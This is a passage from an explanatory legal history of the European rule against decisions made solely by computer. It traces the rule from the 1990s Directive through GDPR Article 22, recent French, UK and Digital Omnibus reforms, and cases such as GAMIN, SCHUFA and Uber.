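In 1992 the Commission gave a new reason for the rule. Computers were using "more and more sophisticated software, and even expert systems", and their results had an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". A decision-maker might give such a result too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities".

An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist. Its builders might interview an experienced loan officer and turn what he knows into several hundred rules, such as "if the applicant has changed jobs twice in a year and has no savings, ask for a guarantor". The program applies the rules that fit a case, feeds their results into further rules and arrives at a recommendation. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics this way. People had to write the rules because these programs did not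 learn from large collections of examples, as most of today's AI systems do.

Such a program might impress an official more than a table of points would, because it seems to contain the judgment of someone more expert than he is, and many expert systems could list the rules behind their answers. But the rules cover only the situations the specialist thought of, and the list does not show what the specialist forgot. The French inquiry had made the same objection to automated teaching, and the Commission's word "abdicating" recalls the inquiry's *démission*. Like the French, the Commission saw the danger as mainly in the future, writing that it "may become" a major problem. In 2000 Bygrave still thought that fully automated decisions of this kind were far from widespread, although computers already did much of the work of assessing credit, insurance premiums and welfare claims.

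The remedy depends on whether one accepts the reason given in 1990 or the one given in 1992. If the problem is that the applicant has no say, the bank should listen to him before it decides. If the problem is that the employee defers to the machine, the bank needs an employee with the time, knowledge and authority to disagree with it. A bank can do one without the other, since an employee might read an applicant's letter and then follow the score anyway, or examine the file carefully but never contact the applicant. The Commission's exception for contracts required only that the applicant could defend his point of view, so it was closer to the 1990 reason than to the one the Commission was giving at the time.

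### What the governments changed

The draft then went to the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. They disagreed over whether to have a rule on automated decisions at all, according to Djeffal, who cites a German commentary on the Directive.

It is harder to establish who was on which side. CIPIL, a research centre at Cambridge, lists the drafting papers, which include records of dozens of meetings of the Council's working party from February 1991 onwards. The Banking Federation, whose members had an interest in credit scoring, sent comments in February 1993. France sent notes in March and November that year, and Denmark, Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom submitted a joint note in October. None of the titles mentions automated decisions.

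The evidence that French officials had a hand in the rule is therefore indirect. The strongest evidence is the 1990 wording. The CNIL also hosted a conference of data protection commissioners in Paris in September 1990. The Belgian regulator's *avis n 093 1990* (Autorité de protection des données, 1990) recorded that the main principles of the Commission's proposal were publicly presented there, less than a week after the date on the published package. The CNIL was clearly close to the project, but that does not show that French officials supplied the clause, which anyone in Brussels could have copied from the French statute book.

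The governments agreed their common position in February 1995, and the Directive followed on 24 October with only small changes to the article, which became Article 15.

| | Commission, 1990 | Parliament, March 1992 | Commission, October 1992 | Directive, 1995 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which decisions | Administrative or private ones that assess conduct | Administrative or private ones that assess character | Administrative or private ones with an adverse effect | Any with legal effects or a significant effect |
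| Which computing | Processing that defines a profile or personality | The same | Processing that defines a personality profile | Processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or conduct |
| Exception for contracts | None | Yes, without conditions | If the person gets what he asked for, or has safeguards that must include defending his view | If he gets what he asked for, or has safeguards, such as putting his view |
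| Other exceptions | None | Request or consent | Statute with safeguards | Statute with safeguards |
| The computer's reasoning | No right | Right to know and challenge it | Right to know it | Right to know its "logic" |

In the 1992 text, the safeguards for a refused applicant "must include" a chance to defend his point of view. The common position made this only an example, introduced by "such as". A bank could then argue that some other measure was enough, perhaps an internal check that its scoring system worked properly. The Commission had suggested that internal measures might serve as safeguards, but alongside a compulsory hearing.

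Other changes widened the rule. The directive replaced the condition about a personality profile with one about processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects", such as reliability and conduct. A program that refuses a benefit to anyone who has missed three appointments seems to evaluate conduct, so the claimant whom the French Act probably did not protect now had a right under European law. Legislators could still remove that right by authorising the program in a statute with safeguards.

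### The edges of Article 15

The new wording was vague, and Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it fails if any one of its conditions is not met. He thought the rule clearly excluded a cash machine's refusal to pay out from an empty account, and clearly covered a bank's automatic analysis of someone's payment history. He was less sure about a computer that refuses a pension because the claimant's income and assets are too high, but he leaned towards including it, since the two figures together make a rudimentary profile and indicate the person's creditworthiness. That seems a stretch, because Article 15 depends on what the processing is intended to evaluate, and a pension office that compares someone's income with a limit is not trying to find out whether he pays his debts.

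Advertising was another uncertain case. The brochure in the Commission's example has a trivial effect, but Bygrave thought the rule might apply to a website that uses visitors' browsing history to charge them more than others. He also suggested that being judged by a machine could sometimes be a significant effect in itself, as an insult to a person's dignity.

The word "solely" raises a problem that German lawyers had faced in the 1960s. If a program's output counts as the authority's own decision because people wrote the program, then no decision is ever solely automated. Bygrave rejected this reading because the article would then never apply. He took "solely" to cover any case where nobody actively exercises real influence on the outcome, even if a person's name is on the letter.

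His strongest criticism concerned contracts. Under Article 15, a bank needs no safeguards if it grants the applicant's request, on the assumption that someone who gets what he asked for has nothing to complain about. But a bank's program might offer a woman €10,000 at 9 per cent when an employee who had asked about her new job would have offered her €15,000 at 6 per cent. If she accepts, she pays too high a rate and has no reason to suspect that the program misjudged her. Likewise, a man hired based on a personality test may never learn that he was qualified for a better post.

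### The right to the logic

Article 12 gives people a right to obtain "knowledge of the logic involved" in the automated processing of their data. It comes from Article 3 of the French Act, which gave people the right to know and dispute the computer's reasoning. Parliament had tried to bring over both parts, but the Commission dropped the right to dispute the reasoning in its 1992 draft. All that remained of that right was the chance to put one's view under Article 15, which the governments later made an example of a safeguard.

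Still, Article 12 makes Article 15 much more usable. An applicant who learns that the computer deducted points for his postcode can put his view on that deduction. Bygrave adds that a bank cannot explain a process it does not understand, so the right in effect obliges organisations to understand their systems and keep an accessible record of at least which kinds of data they use and what part each plays. This also helps prevent abdication, because an employee can hardly disagree with a score if nobody in the bank knows how the computer reached it.

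The explanation does not oblige the bank to change anything. On Bygrave's reading, if a person successfully invokes Article 15, the organisation has to review its criteria critically but may keep them all. The bank may also resist giving the explanation, because lenders regard their scoring formulas as secrets. The Commission had listed trade secrets among the interests that could justify restricting access to data, if they weighed as much as the person's own right.

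The Directive also guaranteed people the right to know the logic of automated processing "at least" for the decisions covered by Article 15, so a member state could limit the right to those decisions. In such a country, a refused borrower first had to show that the decision was fully automated, and the logic would have been his best evidence of that. Under the French Act, he only had to show that someone was using the result of automated processing against him.

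## What did the GDPR change, and what has been loosened since?

The 1995 Directive left each country to write its own version of the rule, and the versions differed. In the United Kingdom, a borrower who did not want a computer alone to decide had to notify the bank in writing. On 25 January 2012 the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation, which applies in every member state without the need for national laws.

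### From the proposal to the final text

The Commission's draft kept the Directive's main condition, so it covered only processing intended to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. It also allowed solely automated decisions with the person's consent, an exception the Commission had rejected in 1992 because job applicants can rarely refuse. The Commission had not fully reversed its position, because another article of the draft made consent invalid wherever there was a significant imbalance between the two sides.

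The European Parliament wanted to go much further. In March 2014 it voted 621 to 10 for a text that regulated profiling itself. Under that text, people could object to any profiling. Profiling that significantly affected someone could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and had to include a human assessment and an explanation of the result.

The word "predominantly" would have covered a bank whose employees look at every application but nearly always follow the score. Under "solely", such a bank can argue that its employees make the decisions. But it is hard to say when a decision is predominantly automated, since an employee may think carefully about a case in which almost all the information comes from a score. Parliament's paragraph also seems to contradict itself, because it required a human assessment in every significant case and then gave people a right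 to obtain one.

In June 2015 the governments agreed on their version, which dropped "predominantly" and went back to regulating decisions. The final Article 22 follows that text almost word for word.

| | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, 2014 | GDPR, 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How far the decision may rest on a computer | Not solely | Not solely or predominantly | Not solely |
| Which computing | Processing meant to evaluate or predict personal aspects | Profiling | Any automated processing of personal data |
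| Exception for contracts | If the person gets what he asked for, or has safeguards | If necessary, and the person gets what he asked for and has safeguards | If necessary, with safeguards |
| Exception for consent | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, with safeguards | Explicit consent, with safeguards |
| Minimum safeguards | None fixed | Human assessment and an explanation | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view and to contest |

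The GDPR's biggest change from the Directive was to drop the requirement that the processing evaluate "personal aspects", which descended from the French phrase about a profile or personality. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", so on a plain reading the program need not profile anyone. Bygrave had to stretch the Directive to cover a computer that refuses a pension because the claimant's income is too high, but the GDPR covers it easily. It also covers many of the routine official decisions that the French inquiry thought had to be automatic anyway. A government that wants to automate such decisions now generally needs a statute.

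The GDPR narrowed the contract exception. Under the Directive, the decision only had to be made in the course of entering into or performing a contract, but now it must be necessary for that. The safeguards now also apply when the applicant gets what he asked for, which answers Bygrave's strongest criticism. If a program offers a woman a small loan at a high rate, she can ask an employee to look at her case, though she still has to suspect that something is wrong.

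Consent has to be explicit and freely given. The Commission's rule about imbalance ended up in the preamble in a weaker form, with public authorities as the main example. Even so, consent is probably not free if a bank refuses to deal with anyone who withholds it.

The GDPR made safeguards compulsory for decisions based on a contract or consent. When a statute authorises the decision, the statute sets the safeguards, so a benefit claimant may have weaker rights than a borrower. The right to an explanation that Parliament wanted appears only in the preamble, which is not binding by itself. In the Austrian case about a phone contract, the Court of Justice later derived a similar right from the rules on access to one's data.

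The GDPR also gave regulators the power to fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 22.

### The Finnish loan under the new text

If the Finnish borrower applied today, the lender would have to tell him beforehand that a computer would decide, and give him meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. The lender would also have to show that one of the three exceptions applied, most likely the one for contracts.

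How strict that exception is depends on the word "necessary". In guidelines finalised in February 2018, the member states' data protection authorities said that an automated decision is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. Their example of a necessary one was shortlisting by an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot do it by hand. A lender with forty applications a day would therefore have a weaker case than one with forty thousand. The Finnish Ombudsman did accept that Svea Ekonomi's service met the test.

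After the refusal, the man could tell an employee his income. The guidelines require the employee to thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds.

He might also challenge the points for his mother tongue. A solely automated decision may not use data that reveal ethnic origin unless the person explicitly consents or a statute allows it for a substantial public interest. Language is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, but a Finnish court might accept that it reveals ethnic origin. Sex and age are not sensitive data under the GDPR, so he would still have to challenge those points under discrimination law.

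For borrowers, then, the ban usually works as a right to a second look, much like the German law of 2001.

### Ban or right?

Article 22 gives the data subject "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. Lawyers disagreed about whether this forbids such decisions outright or only lets people object to them.

The text gives good grounds for reading Article 22 of the GDPR as a right to object rather than a ban. The article is in the chapter on the rights of the data subject, in a section whose title begins with the right to object. The GDPR's drafters used explicit language when they wanted a ban, as in the rule that processing sensitive data "shall be prohibited". A directive on police data, adopted on the same day as the GDPR in April 2016, requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them. Many customers also like an instant answer,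 and a ban requires lenders to justify automated decisions that those customers never minded.

The authorities took the opposite view in their 2018 guidelines. They argued that the word "right" does not mean that people must invoke it to be protected. They also pointed to the preamble, which says solely automated decisions "should be allowed" in the three excepted cases, implying that they are not allowed in others. They also thought that a ban protects people automatically, which matters because rejected applicants often do not know that the decision was automated.

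The structure of Article 22 is a further argument that it applies even to people who have not objected. If it applied only to those who objected, a bank could make automated decisions about everyone who said nothing, without giving them any of the safeguards it must give customers who explicitly agreed. It would be strange for people who were never asked to have less protection than people who consented.

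The Court of Justice sided with the authorities in the SCHUFA judgment. It relied on the list of exceptions and the preamble, but discussed the point too briefly to answer the arguments based on the wording. The result still seems right, mainly because the safeguards make little sense under the other reading.

### The modernised Convention 108

The Council of Europe took a different approach in its revised data protection treaty, Convention 108, which opened for signature in October 2018. The revised treaty gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". The reasoning is very close to that of the European Commission in 1990, which was that people should be able to influence decisions about them. The treaty makes an exception for decisions that a statute authorises with suitable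 safeguards. No exception is needed for contracts, because a bank can comply by considering what the applicant has to say.

The revised treaty also gives people a right to learn the reasoning behind data processing when an organisation applies the results to them. France had enacted much the same right in Article 3 of the 1978 Act, but the original 1981 treaty left it out. By mid-2025, too few states had ratified the revised treaty for it to take effect.

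### France relaxes its own rule

France had already loosened its ban in 2004, when it brought its law into line with the Directive and exempted many decisions about contracts. A law of 20 June 2018 went much further. The GDPR lets member states authorise solely automated decisions by statute, and France did so for official decisions about individuals in general. A French authority may now leave such a decision to an algorithm even if it involves assessing someone's conduct, which the government's bill of 1976 had set out to prevent.

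The law bars the algorithm from using sensitive data and requires the authority to tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, what the main rules are. If he appeals to the authority, a computer alone may not decide the appeal. The authority must also control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain, in detail and in plain terms, how it applied to him. The stricter rule for courts remained, so a French judge still may not base a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated evaluation of his personality.

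A group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes. They argued that officials would be giving up their power to weigh cases, and that if algorithms could learn, the rules they applied would no longer be rules that an authority had made. The Council rejected the challenge on 12 June 2018, reasoning that the authority has to define the algorithm's rules and criteria in advance and that the algorithm may apply only the law in force. But it barred authorities from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules, unless they control and approve the revisions. Authorities also may not rely solely on an algorithm whose working they cannot disclose because of a legally protected secret.

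The French inquiry had wanted a person to exercise judgment about each case. The Council thought it enough that people had settled the rules beforehand and that an official would consider any appeal. Hans Peter Bull had taken much the same view in West Germany in 1964. Under this approach, if a computer refuses a benefit because the claimant missed three appointments, no official will learn that the claimant was in hospital for one of them unless he appeals.

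The limit on self-revising algorithms still seems to let an authority train a model on thousands of old files, stop the training and then use it, because the model's rules do not change while it is in use. The duty to explain may be more of an obstacle, since the authority would have to say in detail how the model reached its answer about a particular claimant. In Germany, by contrast, administrative procedure law has since 2017 allowed fully automated official acts only where a legal provision permits them and the law leaves the official no discretion or room for judgment.

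### The United Kingdom reverses the starting point

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as national law when it left the European Union. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. An organisation may now make solely automated decisions on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. The old kind of restriction now applies only to decisions that use sensitive data.

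The safeguards remain, along with a duty to inform the person about the decision. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", a test European regulators had already set out in guidelines. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a future government could tighten or relax the test without a new Act.

A borrower refused in Britain is in nearly the same position as one refused in the Union, since a European lender can usually rely on the contract exception. The Act matters more where there is no contract. Suppose a company runs a database of suspected fraudsters. Its program adds a man's name, and shops stop accepting his orders. In the Union, if the listing itself counts as a significant decision, the company needs either a statute that authorises it or the man's explicit consent, which he is unlikely to give. In Britain,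 the company may rely on its interest in preventing fraud, provided it offers him the safeguards.

The British government argued that the old rule was unclear and discouraged useful automation, and that the safeguards were what protected people. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, objected that the change leaves people to find and challenge bad decisions themselves. Both have a point, because the safeguards are already the main protection in contract cases, but they help only people who complain. A claimant who is ill or afraid of the benefits office may not complain. In December 2025 the European Commission nevertheless renewed its decision that British law protects personal data well enough for data to flow freely to Britain, so it evidently did not regard a general ban as essential.

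### The Digital Omnibus

A month earlier, on 19 November 2025, the Commission had proposed to rewrite Article 22 itself as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Union's digital laws. In a reply to the Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, the European Commission (2026) described its changes to the GDPR as targeted and agreed that rules favouring innovation should come with high standards of fundamental rights.

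The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a negotiating text of 21 May, contains the Commission's proposed wording with the governments' later changes marked. The Commission's version no longer mentions a right. A decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where that decision" falls under one of the three existing exceptions. For contracts, the Commission added that a decision can be necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

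The new opening still forbids everything outside the exceptions, because of the words "only where", although it is phrased like a permission. It is arguably a clearer ban than the present text, which a court had to rule was a ban. The safeguards would stay.

The clause on contracts matters more. A human could in principle make any decision about a contract, so the exception would never apply if that possibility alone showed that automation was unnecessary. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls the clause the Commission's most useful clarification of the article. The digital rights network EDRi warns in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the clause could make automated decisions easier to justify whenever there is a contract.

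EDRi's concern seems justified. A lender always needs some decision on an application, so if it no longer matters whether an employee could have made it, the word "necessary" excludes very little. Under the Commission's preamble, an organisation with several equally effective automated systems should choose the least intrusive, but it would not have to consider using a person instead. Large online lenders might notice no difference, since regulators like the Finnish Ombudsman already accept their systems as necessary. An employer with fifty applicants, however, could leave the decision entirely to a machine, which the 2018 guidelines do not allow.

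Two other parts of the package could affect Article 22. One would have made data personal only for an organisation that can realistically identify the individual. An agency that scored coded records for a bank, and could not tell who the applicants were, could then argue that it held no personal data and that the GDPR did not apply to it, although under the SCHUFA judgment its score may be the decision. In the other, the Commission wanted to let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". This might include a borrower who asks how the computer scored him because he wants to sue for discrimination. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that the European Trade Union Institute expects the package to weaken employees' data rights, and that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights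 as workers.

The data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they had serious concerns about some of the GDPR changes. They opposed the new definition of personal data, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in the Union's own institutions, said it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The consumer organisation BEUC objected in *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal went far beyond targeted changes.

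### Where the reform stands in December 2026

The governments were divided over Article 22, or at least changed their position. Their first compromise text, in February 2026, deleted the Commission's rewrite, according to EDRi. The May text brought a rewrite back, but restored the "right not to be subject" and moved the clarification about contracts to the preamble, which can guide judges but does not bind them.

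The May wording may be flawed because it requires the *processing* to be necessary for the contract, whereas the present GDPR requires the *decision* to be. Read literally, this might require the lender to show that it needed a computer, even though the preamble allows it to automate a decision that a human could make.

Barczentewicz thinks the governments have handed too much to the European Data Protection Board, whose strict interpretations he blames for making the reform necessary. One of his examples is the Board's task of issuing guidelines on the criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22, but it has had that task since 2018. More generally, he fairly complains that a clarification in the preamble leaves companies dependent on how regulators read it. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv also accused the governments of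 retreating from simplification.

On 21 October the Council of the EU settled the governments' negotiating position, which kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The position may differ from the May text on Article 22, because the two differ elsewhere. In May the governments had moved a provision on using personal data for AI into the preamble, and by October it was an article again. The privacy group noyb, in its *AI*, condemned that provision as a "digital expropriation" of Europeans.

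Two European Parliament committees share responsibility for the proposal. Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party leads for the industry committee, and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats leads for the civil liberties committee. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), their joint June draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 amendments that members have since proposed on the GDPR and the rules on electronic privacy.

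Parliament must agree its position before it can begin negotiations with the governments. The European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for late November mentions votes on two other simplification packages but none on this one, so Parliament had probably not done so by early December. Until the two sides agree on a new text, Article 22 applies as the Union adopted it in 2016.

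## Has the rule ever stopped a machine from deciding?

The rule has stopped machines from deciding, but rarely, and the clearest cases date from 2017 or later. Before then, regulators and courts that examined a computer system usually found a person near the end of the process and concluded that the rule did not apply. Some of these systems still had to stop because they broke other parts of the law.

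### Priority children

The CNIL faced this problem in one of its first large cases, which concerned GAMIN, the health ministry's system for processing infants' health certificates. The system dated from 1973 and by 1981 covered 34 départements, home to 60 per cent of France's young children. The computer weighed about 170 medical and social risk factors and printed a slip for each child it classed as a priority. Local child health teams used the slips to choose which families to help first.

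In June 1981 the CNIL gave GAMIN an unfavourable opinion. According to its *2eme rapport d'activité* (1982), the CNIL accepted that a slip could count as a profile under Article 2 of the 1978 Act, but found that the ban did not apply because the slip was only one element in the doctor's decision. It relied instead on Article 1, which forbids computing that harms human identity or rights, and Article 3, the right to know and dispute a computer's reasoning. Some risk factors were facts, but others depended on the opinion of the doctor who had filled in the certificate, and the program combined these into further factors. The ministry could go on using GAMIN for anonymous statistics and had a year to change the rest.

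The CNIL's reasoning on Article 2 covers only the children whom the computer flagged. A doctor read each slip, but if the computer printed none, perhaps nobody looked at the child's certificates, in which case the program had in effect decided that the family did not need help. But processing was sometimes so slow that the teams made their choice before the slips arrived, so at least some doctors were not depending on the computer.

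Other early cases also depended on rules about files. The CNIL's *9e rapport d'activité 1988* (1989) records that the CNIL had issued 751 favourable and 19 unfavourable opinions on official systems by the end of 1988. That year it ordered a hotel owners' association in Nice to shut down an online list of guests who had not paid their bills, because the list was undeclared and badly secured and recorded people's racial origin. It also inspected a file in which every motor insurer in France could see whose policy another company had cancelled after an accident or a missed payment, much like the file Raymond Forni had described to the Assembly in 1977. The CNIL did not object to insurers using the shared file, but told them to inform the people listed.

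### Did France outlaw credit scores?

The CNIL's own documents show that it did not treat credit scores as illegal under the 1978 Act, contrary to a common claim. When its staff inspected lenders in 1984, they objected that the lenders had declared their systems incorrectly. The CNIL issued a recommendation on credit in 1985, which lenders challenged before the Conseil d'État, and it negotiated a new one with the industry in 1988. The 1988 recommendation required lenders to declare the variables in their scores and the weight of each one, which would make little sense if the CNIL thought scores were illegal.

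Article 2 barred lenders from refusing someone on the score alone, and the CNIL repeated this for decades. In 2005 it reminded banks that a score could help a lender decide but could not replace the lender's own decision. According to the CNIL's *Note d'information sur les conséquences au regard de la loi* (2005), the computer granted loans automatically above a certain number of points, and a bad score "strongly" encouraged the bank to refuse. Inspectors had found that branch staff were poorly trained in what the scores meant and sometimes misread them to the customer's disadvantage. An employee could still sign a refusal without understanding the score, and that signature was enough for the bank to comply with Article 2.

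The CNIL had more influence over what went into the scores, until it lost a case about nationality. In 1998, after complaints that lenders were turning down Turkish, Yugoslav and North African applicants, it inspected eight lenders with about 80 per cent of the market and barred them from using nationality in a score. Banking associations sued. According to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the Conseil d'État tested the ban against Convention 108's rule that data must be adequate, relevant and not excessive. It annulled the ban in October 2001 because it considered nationality relevant to the risk of not being repaid. It also found no discrimination, partly because no lender rejected an application without examining it individually.

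The individual examination that made scoring lawful under Article 2 thus also helped the lenders defend a variable that the CNIL thought discriminatory. The court did not ask how often employees had overruled scores that marked applicants down for being Turkish.

Jacques Fauvet, the CNIL's president, who had run *Le Monde* when it published the article on SAFARI, had seen the weakness earlier. In the preface to the CNIL's *6e rapport d'activité* (1986), he predicted that with expert systems and artificial intelligence, helping to decide would turn imperceptibly into deciding. He wondered whether the law and the CNIL could still enforce Article 2 then. Three years later he wrote more confidently that Articles 2 and 3 already answered the questions that expert systems raised. That was true of the wording, but the decisions on GAMIN and credit scoring suggest that his earlier doubt was better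 founded.

### Different rules in different countries

When the member states put Article 15 of the 1995 Directive into their own laws, they disagreed about whether it was a ban. Belgium made it one, while Sweden let the person ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Under a 1996 Italian law, courts and administrations could not base an assessment of someone's conduct solely on an automated profile. Private decisions of this kind were allowed, but people could object to them, though not always if the decision concerned a contract.

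Suppose a computer refused a woman both a loan and a benefit because it classed her as unreliable. In Sweden she could have asked for both refusals to be reconsidered. In Italy the benefits office would have broken the law by letting the computer decide, but the bank would have had to answer only if she objected. Italy's distinction between the two follows the view, defended by Alain Peyrefitte in the French Assembly, that the state's computers are more dangerous than a company's.

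Few people relied on any of these laws, and Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found little case law under the Directive. In one of the few judgments, France's highest criminal court ruled in 1998 on a case against physiotherapists whose prosecutors had used a computer to compare their treatments and fees with their colleagues'. The court held that the comparison did not define anyone's profile or personality. The French inquiry of 1975 had called for a person to examine the case before anyone drew conclusions from such statistics.

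In January 2018 the Italian authority took a broader view of profiling when it fined a car-sharing company €60,000 for using a computer to set customers' rates according to their habits and characteristics. The company argued that it did not permanently attach the data to anyone. The authority answered that a computer alone was analysing people's habits, and Italy's Supreme Court agreed in 2021. The case was similar to an example Bygrave gave in 2000, when he suggested that the rule might cover a website that charged some visitors more than others.

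The CNIL's clearest success under the old law came in 2017. French universities had to admit school leavers to many courses without selecting them. When a course was oversubscribed, a national computer system allocated places by where applicants lived, their family situation and the order of their preferences, and then by lot if necessary. Nobody looked at the individual applications. The CNIL ordered the ministry to stop deciding by computer alone, and from 2018 a new system, Parcoursup, passed applications to committees at the universities. Many of these committees use software to produce a first ranking, so applicants still depend on how closely someone reads their files.

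### Why one signature was enough

The university system was an easy case because it had no human step. Most organisations had one, and under the Directive a court that found a human step would generally end its inquiry there.

The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, took this approach in January 2014. A woman had failed to get finance for a car because the credit agency SCHUFA had sent out incorrect information about her. She wanted to know how SCHUFA calculated her score. The court gave her the right to learn which of her data went into it, but not the formula, the weights or the groups with which SCHUFA compared her, because these were trade secrets. The court also rejected the argument that the score was an automated decision. It held that a score is one only if the organisation responsible for the decision relies on it exclusively, without examining the case further. A score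 that only helps to prepare a decision does not count if a person still has to make the final decision.

Lenders rarely had to prove that their employees had examined anything. An applicant could not see how the bank had handled his application, and the agency that knew how the score worked had not made the decision to refuse him. He also had little reason to sue, since winning would usually have brought him only a second look by an employee of the same bank.

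The GDPR brought more cases. By April 2022 Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna had collected more than 70 from 18 countries and the United Kingdom, 19 of them court rulings and the rest mostly decisions and guidance from regulators. Many of the cases involved students, delivery riders and drivers, borrowers, or people claiming benefits. In several countries, limited human involvement was still enough to take a case outside Article 22.

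Regulators and courts often acted against automated systems without relying on Article 22. French and Swedish schools had to give up facial recognition at the gate or in the classroom because they had no lawful ground for it and did not need it. The Dutch data protection authority relied on the general duty to process data fairly when it found that the tax service had discriminated by using parents' dual nationality to look for childcare benefit fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag likely benefit fraudsters, because it violated the human right to private life. The court left open whether Article 22 applied. These decisions were in the tradition of the GAMIN opinion, and they probably protected people better than Article 22 would have, since having an employee confirm each flag would not have made the systems fair.

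Article 22 mattered more for workers. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho's software scored its riders and let those with high scores choose their shifts first. Riders had no proper way to get a person to reconsider their scores. The authority fined the company another €5 million in 2024, partly for the same failing.

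### Drivers against Uber and Ola

In 2020 drivers from Britain and Portugal took the taxi platforms Uber and Ola to court in Amsterdam, where the companies have their European headquarters. Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts because software had detected signs of fraud, such as suspicious cancellations. Uber said that staff in Kraków investigated each case, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. In March 2021 the district court accepted this and found that Article 22 did not apply to the closures, but that it did apply to an Ola system that, with no human involved, deducted money from drivers' earnings for invalid journeys.

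The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the Uber ruling in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff had any real influence on the decision to close the drivers' accounts. Nobody at the company had talked to the drivers, and Uber did not explain what its investigators knew or how qualified they were. The staff's role was little more than symbolic, so the decision was solely automated.

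The appeal court looked at the same two employees as the district court, but asked for evidence of what they had done. This matters because a company can easily prove that it has a review team, but may find it much harder to prove that the team exercises judgment. The court also held that drivers had a right to learn how the software allocated journeys and set fares. Uber's explanations did not satisfy the courts, and in October 2023 a judge ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

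### The SCHUFA judgment

In the Uber case, the company made its own decisions, but in the SCHUFA case, as in the German case of 2014, an agency calculated a score and a bank refused the loan. The complainant had asked SCHUFA to explain her score, and the data protection commissioner of Hesse had refused to intervene. An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

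Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. As an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, nobody disputed that a refusal of credit is serious enough, or that SCHUFA's computer produces its scores automatically. The hard question was whether a score counts as a decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that a credit agency makes a decision when it produces a score that banks rely on heavily. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble gives the word a broad meaning, which can include the result of a calculation. The Court treated scoring as a form of profiling because it evaluates someone's ability to pay. It also found that when banks nearly always refuse a consumer with a low score, the score itself significantly affects that consumer.

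The Court rejected the German reading mainly because it would have left a gap. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank would have been unable to. SCHUFA could also have calculated scores without meeting any of the conditions of Article 22.

Under this solution, whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends, awkwardly, on what someone else does with its score. The same score is a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a certain number, but only information at a bank that reads each application carefully. SCHUFA may not know how a bank uses its scores. The Court did not say how much reliance is "strong", except that refusing in almost all cases where the score is too low is enough. The legal news service Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that the rule still applies if a bank's employees nearly always follow the score. This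 reading comes close to adding the word "predominantly", which the European Parliament had failed to get into the GDPR.

This test also differs from the one in the Uber case, where the Amsterdam judges asked what the employees did. The Court of Justice relied on how often the banks refused. The two tests can give different results, because a careful loan officer might agree with a reliable score 98 times in 100, while a careless one might overrule it at random.

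The judgment did not stop SCHUFA from calculating scores. The agency needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. The one for contracts may apply, because it refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", which need not be the controller that calculated the score. As the law firm Michalsons notes, the Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether a German statute on scoring provided another exception. The Court seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with the GDPR. A separate judgment the same day may have helped more borrowers directly, by forbidding credit agencies to keep data on discharged debts for longer than the public insolvency register does.

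Two weeks later, in December 2023, Austria's highest administrative court applied the SCHUFA judgment to an algorithm used by the country's employment service. The algorithm sorted jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work, which affected how much support they got. The data protection authority had prohibited it in 2020, but a lower court had lifted the prohibition because counsellors had the final say, just as a doctor's final say had been enough for the CNIL in 1981. The highest court set that ruling aside and held that the lower court had to find out how far the counsellors really relied on the algorithm.

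### What an applicant can find out

If a credit score counts as a decision, the agency has to explain it. In February 2025, the Court of Justice set out what the explanation must include, in the Austrian case about a mobile phone contract. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had refused to give details of its scoring, citing its trade secrets.

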